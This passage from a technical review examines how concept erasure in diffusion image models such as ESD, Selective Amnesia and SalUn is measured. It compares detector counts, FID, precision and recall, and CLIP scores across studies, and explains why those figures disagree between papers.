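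Generated images can settle the two claims about prompts, at least for the prompts tried. They can't prove that a concept has been removed from the model, because an untested input may still bring it back. Most published figures, including almost every unlearning accuracy (UA), come from prompts that name the concept. I2P is the main exception, since many of its prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it.

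### What the detectors count

NudeNet marks the body parts it finds in an image and gives each a confidence score. It has separate labels for covered and exposed parts, and researchers count only the exposed ones. Heng and Soh counted every exposed part that scored at least 0.6, the default threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more real nudity.

A detector's false positives matter most after a successful erasure, when few real cases remain. NudeNet flagged female genitalia in 16 of the I2P images from Selective Amnesia, but Heng and Soh looked at them and found that only ten were correct. It also often labelled men's chests as female breasts. After manually checking for male genitalia, Gandikota and colleagues concluded that ESD had removed them completely, but NudeNet flagged three cases when Heng and Soh ran it on ESD's images.

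Suppose NudeNet raises 20 false alarms in any batch, and a method cuts the real cases from 780 to 80. The method has removed about 90% of the nudity, but NudeNet's count falls from 800 to 100, a cut of 87.5%. False alarms make up a larger share of the count when a method leaves fewer real cases.

One picture can also add several detections to the count. When Heng and Soh generated 1,000 images from "a photo of a naked person" with the original model, NudeNet found 1,389 female breasts and 1,013 armpits. The 796 detections that Gandikota and colleagues report on I2P are probably body parts too, although their paper describes them as images. Heng and Soh's counts for the same model and prompts add up to 809 across all body parts, and the two totals would hardly be so close if one of them counted each picture only once.

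For objects, the usual detector is ResNet-50, a classifier that gives each image one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. When the erased class is church, UA counts both a building labelled as a monastery and a grey smear as successful forgetting.

Classifiers may also misjudge an erased model's images, because they learn from ordinary photographs and these images may not resemble any. *EMMA*, a benchmark for concept erasure (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), compared three detectors with human labels on images that models generated for four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant), with 50 images per object and method.

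| Detector | Correct on the original model's images | Correct on ESD's images |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, an object classifier | 97.0% | 69.8% |
| ShareGPT4V, a captioning model | 100.0% | 39.5% |
| CLIP | 96.5% | 51.9% |

Their test didn't include ResNet-50, and it mixed prompts that name the object with prompts that describe it, so the numbers don't transfer directly to Imagenette. They are still a reason to doubt that a half-point difference in UA is meaningful, because a detector that is right 97% of the time on normal images may be much worse on the images used to measure UA.

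### How much ESD removes

On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced NudeNet's count from 796 to 134. Heng and Soh measured a drop from 809 to 133, and Wu and colleagues measured one from 743 to 120, so all three teams found a cut of 83% to 84%. Hardly any result in the field has been replicated more closely. However, Heng and Soh used the published ESD weights, so they replicated the measurement but not the training.

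The measured reduction depends on the detector. Chen and colleagues used an image-questioning model and measured a 72% reduction for ESD-u with the single word "nudity". In Wu and colleagues' four-way comparison, SalUn and EraseDiff both removed more of the concept than ESD did.

Gandikota and colleagues also tested I2P's other categories, using NudeNet together with Q16, a classifier that flags many kinds of inappropriate content. They tried two versions of ESD-u at $\eta = 1$, one that erased "nudity" and one that erased a prompt of 20 terms, including violence, blood, suicide and drug use.

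| I2P category | Original model | "nudity" erased | 20 terms erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 16% | 17% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 16% |
| Violence | 43% | 37% | 24% |
| Shocking | 52% | 41% | 16% |

The long prompt worked about as well as the single word on sexual content and much better on violent and shocking images. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' result, in which ESD-u with 14 words removed only 6.40% of unsafe images. The two tests used different detectors, but a long list of targets still needs to be tested in ESD before anyone relies on it.

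For artists, the evidence comes from human ratings rather than a classifier. In Gandikota and colleagues' study, 13 participants each gave about 170 ratings. Erasure with ESD-x lowered the average rating from 3.21 to 1.12, which reduced its distance from the bottom of the scale to about 5% of the original.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" compared ESD-x with two techniques that don't change the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each generation step away from a concept, scored 2.00, so by the same calculation about 45% of the resemblance remained. Putting the artist's name in a negative prompt scored 2.22, which leaves about 55%.

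Every prompt in the artist study named the artist, as in "Art by [name]", which is the kind of prompt ESD-x handles best. A low rating can also mean that the picture had no particular style, which would satisfy the artist but perhaps not the user.

### Two papers, one method, different churches

ESD's results on object classes are much less settled. Gandikota and colleagues erased each Imagenette class with ESD-u, generated 500 images of it, and found that ResNet-50 still recognised the class in 12.6% of them on average. Fan and colleagues reran ESD to compare it with SalUn and reported a UA of 99.40%, meaning that the classifier recognised the erased class in only 0.6% of images.

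| Class | Original model | ESD in its developers' test | ESD in SalUn's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 1.4% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 0.2% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Tench | 78.4% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Chain saw | 66.0% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 0.6% |

Chance can't explain the difference between the two teams' results, because with 500 images the margin of error on the 54.2% for churches is about four points. The prompts don't explain it either, since one team put "an image of a" before the class name and the other put "an image of". Both teams used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet.

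A difference in ESD variant is a more promising explanation. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u at $\eta = 1$, while Fan and colleagues label the method only "ESD" in their results and may have used ESD-x, which modifies a different set of layers. But Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested both variants on 13 concepts: nine of the ten Imagenette classes, an airliner and three painters' styles. The share of images still recognised was 1.0% for ESD-u and 3.6% for ESD-x. Even if all of ESD-u's recognised images had been churches, the share for that class could hardly have exceeded 13%.

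So ESD-u can produce results close to those in SalUn's paper, and a switch to ESD-x isn't needed to explain them. Longer training doesn't explain them either, since Lu and colleagues trained for 200 steps at twice the original learning rate, whereas Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps.

The best lead is the sampler, the procedure that turns noise predictions into an image. A deterministic sampler only removes predicted noise, while others also add a little new noise at each step. Lu and colleagues report that erased models generated the target close to 0% of the time with the standard deterministic sampler. With two common samplers that add noise, ESD-u generated it 13.0% and 13.8% of the time, close to the original model's 12.6%.

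Fan and colleagues used DDIM, normally a deterministic sampler, with 100 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. Gandikota and colleagues don't name the sampler they used for the object test. If it added noise, most of the contradiction would disappear. However, they mention DDIM elsewhere in the paper, and the match between 13.0% and 12.6% could be a coincidence, since the two averages cover slightly different concepts. Running one set of ESD weights through both kinds of sampler could quickly settle the question.

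Churches may also be unusually sensitive to small differences in training or sampling. Once ESD has removed the crosses, a classifier could give a plain building with a tower any of several labels, so a slight difference might change the label of hundreds of images from "church" to something else. A French horn does not resemble any other class this closely.

The two measurements of ESD differ by 12 percentage points, whatever the cause. SalUn's lead over ESD in Fan and colleagues' own table is 0.42 points, which is far too small to support a ranking.

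### Selective Amnesia and prompts that only hint

Heng and Soh tested nudity erasure by generating one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and another 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The totals below add up all the exposed body parts in their appendix tables, and the brackets show each total as a share of the original model's total.

| Model | I2P prompts | "a photo of a naked person" |
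|---|---|---|
| Original model | 809 | 3,845 |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 (36%) | 768 (20%) |
| ESD-u | 133 (16%) | 254 (7%) |

Selective Amnesia removed 80% of the detections when the prompt named nudity but only 64% on I2P. The gap persists if one counts only breasts, genitals and buttocks, and not armpits or feet, with 85% removed for the explicit prompt and 69% on I2P.

Heng and Soh found that most of the I2P prompts that still produced nudity didn't mention it, but referred to artistic styles or figures associated with nudes. This fits the training, which directly changes the images the model generates for only four explicit words. The images it generates for a painter's name change only if the effect spreads to that name. Replay might also work against forgetting, because if any of the 5,000 replayed prompts produced a nude, training would have preserved it.

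Celebrities are easier to erase, since people usually ask for them by name. Heng and Soh generated 1,000 images from prompts containing "Brad Pitt" and ran a celebrity detector on the faces. The average probability the detector assigned to Pitt fell from 0.606 to 0.075, about 12% of its original value. For Angelina Jolie it fell from 0.738 to 0.077, about 10%. Heng and Soh conclude that their method is better at removing specific, local concepts than global ones such as nudity.

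That explains why Selective Amnesia does worse on I2P than on explicit prompts, but not why it does worse than ESD-u. ESD-u also leaves a larger share of detections on I2P than on the explicit prompt, and the ratio between the two is higher, at 2.5 against 1.8 for Selective Amnesia. Even when the prompt says "naked", Selective Amnesia leaves three times as many detections as ESD-u. A more likely reason is the Fisher penalty, which ESD-u doesn't have. The choice of layers can't be the reason, because Heng and Soh followed ESD-u and trained only the layers outside cross-attention.

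### Describing a concept without naming it

I2P covers only unsafe content, and it wasn't designed to separate prompts that name a concept from prompts that only imply it. Wei and colleagues built EMMA partly to make that separation. It has 206 target concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and the seven categories of I2P. Of the four methods compared here, Wei and colleagues tested only ESD.

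For each concept, Wei and colleagues prepared prompts that were increasingly distant from its name. For a cat, these begin with "cat" and "cutecat", continue with synonyms such as "kitten", and end with short and long descriptions that avoid the word. ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions. To check that the descriptions pointed to the concept, the researchers asked four native English speakers to match 94 of them to one of five options. The speakers chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones.

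Wei and colleagues report the percentage of images *without* the concept. The figures below are 100% minus that number, which gives the percentage in which a detector still found the concept.

| Target | Original model, named | ESD, named | Original model, long description | ESD, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3% | 10.3% | 76.8% | 38.3% |
| Celebrities | 89.7% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
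| Art styles | 67.8% | 1.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Unsafe content | 52.9% | 19.5% | 39.4% | 29.3% |
| Logos | 42.7% | 9.9% | 15.8% | 10.8% |

The original model's columns are essential for judging how much a method has erased. After erasure, a description of a celebrity, such as a summary of Brad Pitt's career, produces that person in 2.1% of images, compared with 7.5% for the original model. The original model could rarely draw celebrities from descriptions, so there was little to erase.

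Dividing ESD's figure by the original model's gives the share of the concept that survives. For objects, this is 11% when the prompt uses the name, 12% with a prefix, 30% with a synonym, 46% with a short description and 50% with a long one. For art styles, it rises similarly from 3% to 41%, although the raw percentages make them look almost fully erased. For unsafe content, 37% survives when the prompt names it and 74% when the prompt describes it at length.

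These ratios are rough where the original model rarely generated the concept. If the logo detector falsely detects a logo in a few percent of all images, those errors remain after erasure and inflate the share of logos that appears to survive. The result for objects is the most reliable because the original model generated them in most images under every kind of prompt.

Wei and colleagues give one row per target type for ESD and don't separate ESD-x from ESD-u. ESD-x should be the weaker of the two on descriptions, and testing both would show how much of the problem comes from training only the cross-attention layers.

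Success with names also does not reliably predict success with descriptions. MACE and UCE, two other methods in the same test, both edit the cross-attention weights. When the prompt named an object, the object still appeared in 1.4% of images with MACE and 17.4% with UCE. With long descriptions, MACE did worse than UCE, at 29.5% compared with 26.2%.

Measured forgetting drops sharply again under adversarial prompts, which someone has designed to bring the erased concept back.

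### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations for why a model no longer draws a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model could still draw it if guided to it in another way. In destruction-based removal, the model has become less likely to produce the concept however it is guided. A prompt for the concept still steers the model towards it, but the model can only produce something similar.

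A model's images may not show whether it can no longer draw churches or just no longer connects the word "church" with them. Stable Diffusion draws a coherent picture even for a random string of letters, so a landscape in response to "church" could mean either.

To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues tried to generate the concept by means other than its name. In one test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 generation steps and the erased model runs the rest. In another, they add extra noise at every step so that generation moves further from its usual path. They compared ESD with several other methods, including gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on images of the target.

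| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the concept | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Original model draws the first 5 steps | 37.8% | 32.5% | 1.1% |
| Original model draws the first 10 steps | 54.8% | 36.9% | 3.2% |
| Extra noise at every step | 30.7% | 27.7% | 2.7% |

The figures give the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. When the models are given only the concept's name, ESD-u and gradient ascent look equally good. But when ESD-u starts from an image that is one-tenth finished, it completes the erased concept in about a third of cases. The unedited model scored 78.0% in the tests that started from a partly finished image.

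This is the strongest evidence that ESD makes the model avoid concepts without destroying them. It is also consistent with ESD's training rule, which changes only the prediction for one prompt. Two of ESD's developers co-wrote the study, so they had no obvious reason to make the method look shallow.

General damage to the model may partly explain why gradient ascent rarely completes erased concepts such as churches, but it can't be the whole explanation. Gradient ascent lowered recognition of unrelated concepts to 52.2%, against 70.4% for ESD-u. A model that still draws half of its other concepts recognisably should complete more than 1.1% of the erased ones.

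The noise test is weaker evidence than its scores suggest, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt with different noise settings and kept the one that CLIP judged closest to the target. A model with an independent 1% chance of drawing the concept in each image would draw it at least once in 24 images about 21% of the time. Much of ESD-u's 27.7% could therefore come from repeated tries. Repeated tries alone can't explain why ESD-u scored higher than gradient ascent, which also had 24 tries per prompt and reached only 2.7%.

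A third test doesn't fit the division at all. Lu and colleagues covered the centre of a picture of the concept and had each model fill the gap. Judged by CLIP similarity to the concept inside the gap, the original model scored 29.5, ESD-x 26.8, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. Here the supposed avoider, ESD-u, restored less of the concept than the supposed destroyer. (The classifier's figures for this test say little, because four-fifths of each picture was never covered.)

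Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division between avoidance and destruction isn't absolute. A model erased with STEREO, a method built to withstand attacks, generated the concept in 3.2% of images after a head start of 5 steps and in 21.2% after 10. It makes more sense to treat them as two ends of a scale, with ESD-x near the avoidance end, ESD-u somewhat further along, and gradient ascent near the destruction end.

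As erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent tended to replace the concept with one consistent alternative, while ESD produced varied images like those the model generates without a prompt. The variety of replacements would be a misleading test of forgetting for Selective Amnesia, SalUn and EraseDiff, because their chosen replacement should appear consistently whether or not the original concept remains in the model.

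Lu and colleagues did not test Selective Amnesia, SalUn or EraseDiff. All three look closer to avoidance by design, since each teaches the model a new response to particular prompts and none lowers the probability of the concept everywhere. The head-start test, in which the original model draws the first few steps and the erased model completes the image, could still show differences between them. If training on noisy pictures of the target itself helps, SalUn and EraseDiff should complete fewer nudes than Selective Amnesia in this test.

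## Image fidelity: what FID measures and what it misses

Erasing a concept can degrade images of unrelated things. Researchers usually check for this with FID, a single score that compares thousands of generated images with a reference set. FID can improve even when a model's images become less varied, and it depends heavily on the number of generated images and the choice of reference set.

### How FID compares two sets of images

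To calculate FID, one runs every image through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and keeps the values from a late layer, normally 2,048 numbers per image. These numbers are the image's features. Each set of images becomes a cloud of points in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and FID treats each cloud as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\Big)$$

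Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two sets, and the first term measures how far apart they are. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The second term measures how much the two covariance matrices differ, and is zero when they are equal.

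With only one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 across the photographs, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 across the generated images. The FID is $1 + 1 = 2$. Half of it comes from the difference in means and half from the generated images varying too little, but this split can't be recovered from the total.

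FID depends only on the means and covariances of the two sets of image features. A feature that is −1 in half the images and 1 in the other half has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The FID between this set and a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is zero, even though the bell curve's most common values, those near 0, never occur in the first set.

FID also depends on the features Inception learned from ImageNet. Almost none of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are kinds of people, so training on them did little to reward learning what makes a face or a hand look right. Erasing nudity seems most likely to damage pictures of people, and FID may be least sensitive to that damage.

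### Photographs or the original model's images

Most papers compare the edited model's images with real photographs, which measures how realistic the images are as a set. Comparing them with the original model's images for the same captions measures how much the erasure changed the model's output.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, did both using 30,000 COCO captions. They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including ESD and Selective Amnesia, with 33 target concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three unsafe themes. The table gives averages over all 33 concepts for five of the methods.

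| Model | FID against photographs | FID against the original model's images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.20 | 0 |
| MACE | 13.31 | 4.56 |
| UCE | 13.78 | 3.38 |
| ESD | 14.17 | 4.48 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 16.20 | 4.48 |
| Selective Amnesia | 26.53 | 21.57 |

MACE's FID against photographs is almost as good as the original model's, but its images differ more from the original model's than UCE's do. Both can be true because two models can differ from the photographs by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose a feature averages 0 in the photographs, 1 in the original model's images and −1 in the edited model's, with equal spreads. Each model then has an FID of 1 against the photographs, but their FID against each other is 4.

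ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion changed the model's output by the same amount, but Safe Latent Diffusion's images ended up further from the photographs. The comparison with the original model is more informative for users who want the erasure to leave everything else unchanged. But it compares whole sets of images, so a model that swapped its pictures for "a bus" and "a kitchen" would score as well as one that matched each picture to its prompt.

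### Does removing nudity improve FID?

Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing nudity with ESD-u improved the model's FID on 30,000 COCO captions, from 14.50 to 13.68. When they tripled the erasure strength, the FID rose to 17.27. They suggest the improvement may come from COCO's lack of nudity. If the original model sometimes draws nudes for harmless captions, removing them should bring its images closer to COCO's photographs.

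This is possible, but later tests mostly count against it. Three other teams measured FID on COCO before and after using ESD to erase nudity or unsafe content.

| Test | Captions | Original model | ESD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD's developers | 30,000 | 14.50 | 13.68 | −0.82 |
| EraseDiff's developers | 30,000 | 15.97 | 15.76 | −0.21 |
| SDD's developers | 10,000 | 16.64 | 17.03 | +0.39 |
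| Benchmark on version 1.5, unsafe themes | 30,000 | 13.20 | 15.73 | +2.53 |

The improvement is much smaller in the second test and turns into a loss in the other two, though it should recur if removing nudity brought the images closer to COCO. The last row is a weaker test because the unsafe themes also include violence. But Moon and colleagues also ran ESD on celebrities, styles and intellectual property, where its FID was between 13.96 and 14.41. ESD's FID was worst on the unsafe themes, where the COCO explanation predicts it should be best.

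MACE's results also support this. Its FID was slightly better than the original model's after it erased celebrities (12.98), styles (13.09) or intellectual property (12.99), but much worse after it erased unsafe themes (22.15). So a model can have a better FID on COCO than the original without having any nudity removed.

The result at triple strength is harder to interpret. ESD-u-3 removes more nudity than ESD-u, so on this explanation alone it should have scored at least as well. But it also damages unrelated images more, which may have outweighed any benefit.

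Another possible explanation is classifier-free guidance, which reduces the variety of generated images. The original model's FID of 14.50 comes from images generated at a guidance scale of 7.5, so lost variety probably accounts for some of their distance from the photographs. An edit that slightly weakened the prompt's effect would restore some of that variety and lower the FID. This is speculation, but it fits the small drop in CLIP score that Gandikota and colleagues measured (from 0.1592 to 0.1585). The improvement might also be noise from one training run.

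An easy, direct test of the nudity explanation would be to run NudeNet on the original model's 30,000 COCO images, discard the ones it flags and recalculate the FID. If the FID stayed near 14.50, the explanation would be wrong.

### How a less varied model gets a better score

FID combines realism and variety in one score, while precision and recall measure them separately. The usual method draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach a fixed number of its nearest real neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

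Wu and colleagues report both measures because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found that models tuned for a low FID tend to produce less varied images. Wu and colleagues tested erasing airplanes from the small CIFAR-10 generator, and the scores cover the other nine classes.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.63 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Further training on the nine classes, no forgetting | 8.21 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
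| Selective Amnesia | 8.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| SalUn | 9.16 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| EraseDiff, replacing airplanes with another class | 8.66 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| EraseDiff, replacing airplanes with random numbers | 7.61 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Every edited model has a better FID than the original but a lower recall, and the model with the best FID has the lowest recall. Judged by FID alone, erasing airplanes would appear to improve images of cats and trucks.

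In the second row, further training on the nine classes, with no attempt to forget anything, gave almost exactly the same FID as Selective Amnesia, so the improvement seems to come from the extra training. Wu and colleagues also attribute the fall in recall, which they take as a sign of overfitting, to fine-tuning with retained data. The reference images in this test were the retained training images, so any method that trained on them got a better FID for imitating them.

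The single-feature formula shows how FID can improve while variety falls. Suppose the photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the original model has a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation, so its FID is 1. If further training moves the model's mean to 0.4 and cuts its standard deviation to 1.6, the FID drops to $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$, although the model has lost a fifth of its spread. If the standard deviation falls to 1 with the mean still at 0.4, the FID is $0.16 + 1 = 1.16$, slightly worse than at the start.

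Selective Amnesia's CIFAR-10 result resembles the first outcome, and its STL-10 result, where recall fell further and FID got worse, resembles the second.

Heng and Soh also trained a CIFAR-10 generator from scratch without airplanes. This model had an FID of 9.46 and a recall of 0.783. Selective Amnesia, at the setting they chose for their sample images, had a better FID of 9.08 and a recall of 0.767. Since retraining is the gold standard, an FID below the retrained model's means that the method has changed something else, not that it erased the concept better.

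Wu and colleagues give precision and recall only for CIFAR-10. They report FID and CLIP scores for Stable Diffusion, so a loss of variety in its images could easily go unnoticed.

### Why figures from different papers can't be compared

FID depends heavily on the number of images used. *Differential Vector Erasure* gives two FIDs for the same unedited model, Flux.1-dev: 115.27 with 480 images and 21.32 with 10,000. The second figure comes from another paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but sample size probably explains most of it.

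FID is inflated for a set of 480 images because the set can vary in at most 479 independent directions, while the feature space has 2,048 dimensions. The estimated covariance matrix therefore shows no spread in at least 1,569 directions, which increases the distance just as a real lack of variety would. The average features are also less certain in a small sample, which increases the distance further.

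Small samples also make it risky to compare methods with each other, even if all are at the same disadvantage. With 480 images, the method that *Differential Vector Erasure* proposes had an FID of 112.63 after erasing single objects and 106.94 after erasing three at a time, both better than the unedited model's 115.27. Yet a classifier recognised 86.3% of the unrelated objects when single objects were erased and only 71.7% when three were, so FID improved as the damage to unrelated objects grew. In the nudity test with 10,000 images, every erased model had a worse FID than the unedited one.

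FID can also change when a different team repeats the test. For Safe Latent Diffusion, Gandikota and colleagues list the published FIDs in their table, 16.90 at the medium setting and 18.76 at the maximum. When they ran the method themselves, they got worse scores of 18.71 and 25.29, which they report in a footnote. The difference at the maximum setting is 6.53 points, more than the gap between most pairs of methods.

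The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.50, 15.97 or 16.64 on COCO, depending on who measured it. Software details, such as how a program resizes images, contribute to such differences because they affect the features. Gandikota and colleagues used clean-fid, a package that standardises these steps. A change from 15 to 16 is meaningful only if one team measured both values in the same way.

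The Imagenette FIDs are the most misleading to compare with others. SalUn averages 1.22 on Imagenette and scores 25.06 on COCO after erasing nudity. Wu and colleagues say they used validation photographs of the classes that should remain as the Imagenette reference and generated 100 images per prompt. That makes 900 images for the nine remaining classes. With so few images and the usual 2,048 features, sampling error alone should push the FID far above 1, as it did for Flux.

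The most likely explanation is that these tests used fewer features. Common FID software can also take 64, 192 or 768 features from earlier layers of Inception, and the smaller sets give much lower values. Wu and colleagues don't say which features they used, so this is an inference. Earlier layers respond more to colours and textures than to whole objects, so such a score would be a poor guide to whether a generated garbage truck is still recognisable.

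This problem may appear in ESD's results. In Fan and colleagues' Imagenette test, ESD had an FID of 1.08 after erasing the French horn, well below its average of 1.49. But in Gandikota and colleagues' test, which used a classifier to measure damage to the other classes, erasing the French horn did more damage than any other erasure. The two teams trained separate models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

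### Why SalUn and Selective Amnesia score near 25

In the four-method comparison, erasing nudity raised the FID on COCO from 15.97 to 25.06 with SalUn and to 25.58 with Selective Amnesia. Nobody has isolated the cause of either increase, but there is some evidence about it.

Selective Amnesia also has a poor FID after erasing concepts other than nudity. Moon and colleagues measured an FID of 23.65 after it erased celebrities, 26.94 after styles, 26.31 after intellectual property and 53.38 after unsafe themes. The clothed people who replaced the nudes can't explain a poor score after erasing a painter's style, so something in the general training procedure must be at least partly responsible.

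One possible reason for Selective Amnesia's higher FID is its longer training. To erase a celebrity, Heng and Soh go through 1,000 replacement images 200 times, which makes 200,000 training examples, compared with 1,000 for ESD. For nudity they make 500 passes. Moon and colleagues needed more than 476 GPU-hours per concept for Selective Amnesia and less than two for ESD, although the first figure includes the Fisher calculation. It is well established that Selective Amnesia trains for much longer, but the effect on FID is an inference.

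The replayed images may also explain Selective Amnesia's poor FID, because guidance reduces variety once when the original model generates them and again when someone uses the edited model. This would fit with Selective Amnesia's CLIP score, which is the best of the four methods, and with the fall in recall on STL-10.

SalUn's high FID depends on its settings, since Chen and colleagues got a much lower FID with a smaller training set. It is less clear whether the size of the set itself made the difference, because more images may simply have meant more training.

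The retained images plausibly explain why more training would hurt, because for nudity they show only clothed people. On Imagenette, the retained data are the other classes, which the test also measures, and there SalUn has a better average FID than ESD. SalUn seems to do well when the test resembles its retained data and badly when it doesn't.

This can't be the whole explanation, because EraseDiff trained on similar pictures and had a much better FID, even when it used the same replacement as SalUn. The difference might come from EraseDiff's smaller retained set (about 400 images, half as many as SalUn's) or its gradient correction.

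One could test whether forgetting causes the rise in FID by training each model on its retained or replayed images alone, without any forgetting, and measuring FID and recall on COCO. If FID still rose to about 25, the forgetting part of the method would not be the cause.

### Alternatives to FID

FID has no sensible reference set for prompts that name the erased concept. If the reference set were real photographs of the concept, a model that failed to forget it would get a better score. For these prompts, Moon and colleagues therefore used an aesthetic score, in which a trained model rates each image separately. Averaged over all four categories, the original model scored 5.34, ESD 5.27 and Selective Amnesia 5.10.

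Such a difference can come partly from the subject of the picture. On unsafe prompts, Safe Latent Diffusion scored 5.32 and the original model 5.10, perhaps because the rating model gives higher scores to harmless scenes than to violent ones. The aesthetic score also can't detect a loss of variety, so a model that produced the same beautiful landscape for every prompt would score very well.

Other replacements, like FID, compare two sets of images. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) drops FID's assumption that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and its average value doesn't depend on the number of images. CMMD makes a similar comparison using features from CLIP. Because CLIP was trained on captioned images, its training probably covered more of what people look like than that of a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. When the reference images are photographs, neither metric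 can detect that an edited model now draws a different but equally realistic bus.

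## Prompt-following after erasure

A Stable Diffusion model edited to erase Brad Pitt should still follow prompts unrelated to him, such as "a bus at a rainy stop". Given "Brad Pitt in a tuxedo, holding an umbrella", it should leave out Pitt but still draw the tuxedo and the umbrella, and presumably someone else wearing the tuxedo. A method can do well on unrelated prompts but fail to draw the rest of a prompt that names the erased concept. The usual test, a CLIP score on COCO captions, covers only unrelated prompts.

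### What the CLIP score measures

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(x, c) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(c)\|}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector for the image and $g(c)$ the vector for the prompt. Researchers average the score over thousands of images.

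Gandikota and colleagues report a CLIP score of 0.1585 for ESD-u, while Wu and colleagues report 30.33 for ESD. Many papers multiply the cosine by 100, but that would only raise the first score to 15.85, just over half the second. The two teams' scores for the unedited model differ just as much (0.1592 and 31.32), so ESD can't be the cause. The scores probably differ because the teams used different versions of CLIP, each of which produces its own vectors. Chen and colleagues' scores of 25 to 26 for ESD seem to be on a third scale.

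Converting the scores to percentages doesn't help, because zero on this scale doesn't mean "no match". An image and an unrelated caption usually still score well above zero, so it is hard to judge how much ESD lost when it lowered the original model's score by 0.4% in one test and 3.2% in the other. If unrelated pairs averaged 20 on Wu and colleagues' scale, the useful range would run from 20 to about 31, and SalUn's loss of 2.41 points would be about a fifth of that range, though only 8% of the score. Scoring the same images against shuffled captions would give the actual average for unrelated pairs.

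The top of the range is also odd, because real COCO photographs scored lower against their own captions (0.1561) than the images from any model Gandikota and colleagues tested. People wrote those captions for those photographs, so Stable Diffusion's images are unlikely to match them better. Guidance probably explains much of the gap, because it pushes an image towards whatever the prompt names, whereas a photograph of a kitchen may also contain a cat and a calendar that its caption doesn't mention. Stable Diffusion also encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, which may raise its images' scores on a CLIP-based measure.

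ESD-u's score loss of 0.0007 means very little, because it is less than a quarter of the gap between the original model and the photographs, and it moves the score towards that of the photographs. Tripling the erasure strength raised the score slightly, to 0.1586, even though it doubled the loss of accuracy on Imagenette objects from 7% to 14%. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that erasure barely affects prompt-following, but this score can't support that conclusion because it misses so much damage.

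### The best CLIP score with the worst FID

In the four-method comparison, Selective Amnesia had the best CLIP score of the edited models but the worst FID. Both can be true because the CLIP score compares each image only with its own caption, so a loss of variety barely affects it. A model that drew the same brown dog in the same pose for every caption about a dog would lose little on CLIP score, but its FID would worsen. Conversely, the COCO photographs have the lowest CLIP score in Gandikota and colleagues' table, but an FID of zero when compared with themselves.

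Selective Amnesia's replay images could plausibly produce this combination. Heng and Soh generated them with strong guidance, which should make the edited model's images match captions better but vary less. Generating the replay images at a lower guidance scale would test this.

### When the prompt names an erased actor

Heng and Soh's celebrity test measures whether the person in an image looks like the erased actor, not whether other details, such as a tuxedo, match the prompt. They used GPT-3.5 to help write 50 prompts containing "Brad Pitt" and 50 containing "Angelina Jolie", and generated 20 images from each prompt. A detector trained on 2,306 celebrities looked for a face in each image, then estimated the probability that it belonged to the erased actor. The score below is the average of that probability over the images in which the detector found a face.

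| Model | No face, Pitt prompts | Pitt score | No face, Jolie prompts | Jolie score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.4% | 0.606 | 11.7% | 0.738 |
| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.020 | 32.6% | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8% | 0.075 | 4.4% | 0.077 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 14.1% | 0.005 | 11.9% | 0.033 |

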